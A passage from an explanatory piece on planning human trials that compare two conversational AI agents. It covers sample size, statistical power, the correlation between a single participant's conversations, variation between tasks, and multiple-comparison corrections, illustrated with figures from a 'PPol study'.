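so the trial needs about 1,450 conversations in all. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. The number depends mostly on the size of the gain. About 350 conversations per agent would be enough to detect a 10-point rise from 29.5%, but a 5-point rise would take about 1,360.

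With its 116 and 123 chats, the PPol study had only about a 21% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.9 points. It needed an observed gap of about 12 points to reach significance. A trial this small can miss a useful gain, and any significant gain it does find will probably be an overestimate.

These figures assume that every conversation is independent, which isn't the case when each participant has several. If participants each talk to only one of the agents, the developer has to multiply the number of conversations by

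1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With 6.6 conversations each, as in the PPol study, and a modest correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 725 to about 1,130 per agent. It is usually better to have everyone use both agents, in random order and without knowing which is which. Differences between people then largely cancel out of the comparison.

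Both agents should also face the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller gives the same reason for comparing models question by question. But repeating a few tasks can't show that a gain extends to new ones. Suppose the true gain averages 6.9 points but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 30 tasks, the number in the PPol study, 725 conversations per agent would give a power of only about 47%. Even unlimited conversations would not raise the power above 71%, so the developer would need more tasks.

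Every extra comparison also adds a chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests four traits with three simulators makes 12 comparisons. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those a developer might prefer not to report. For a trial with people, naming one main outcome in advance is simpler. Simulated tests can then narrow the candidates to two agents, so that the developer uses the human conversations for a single comparison.
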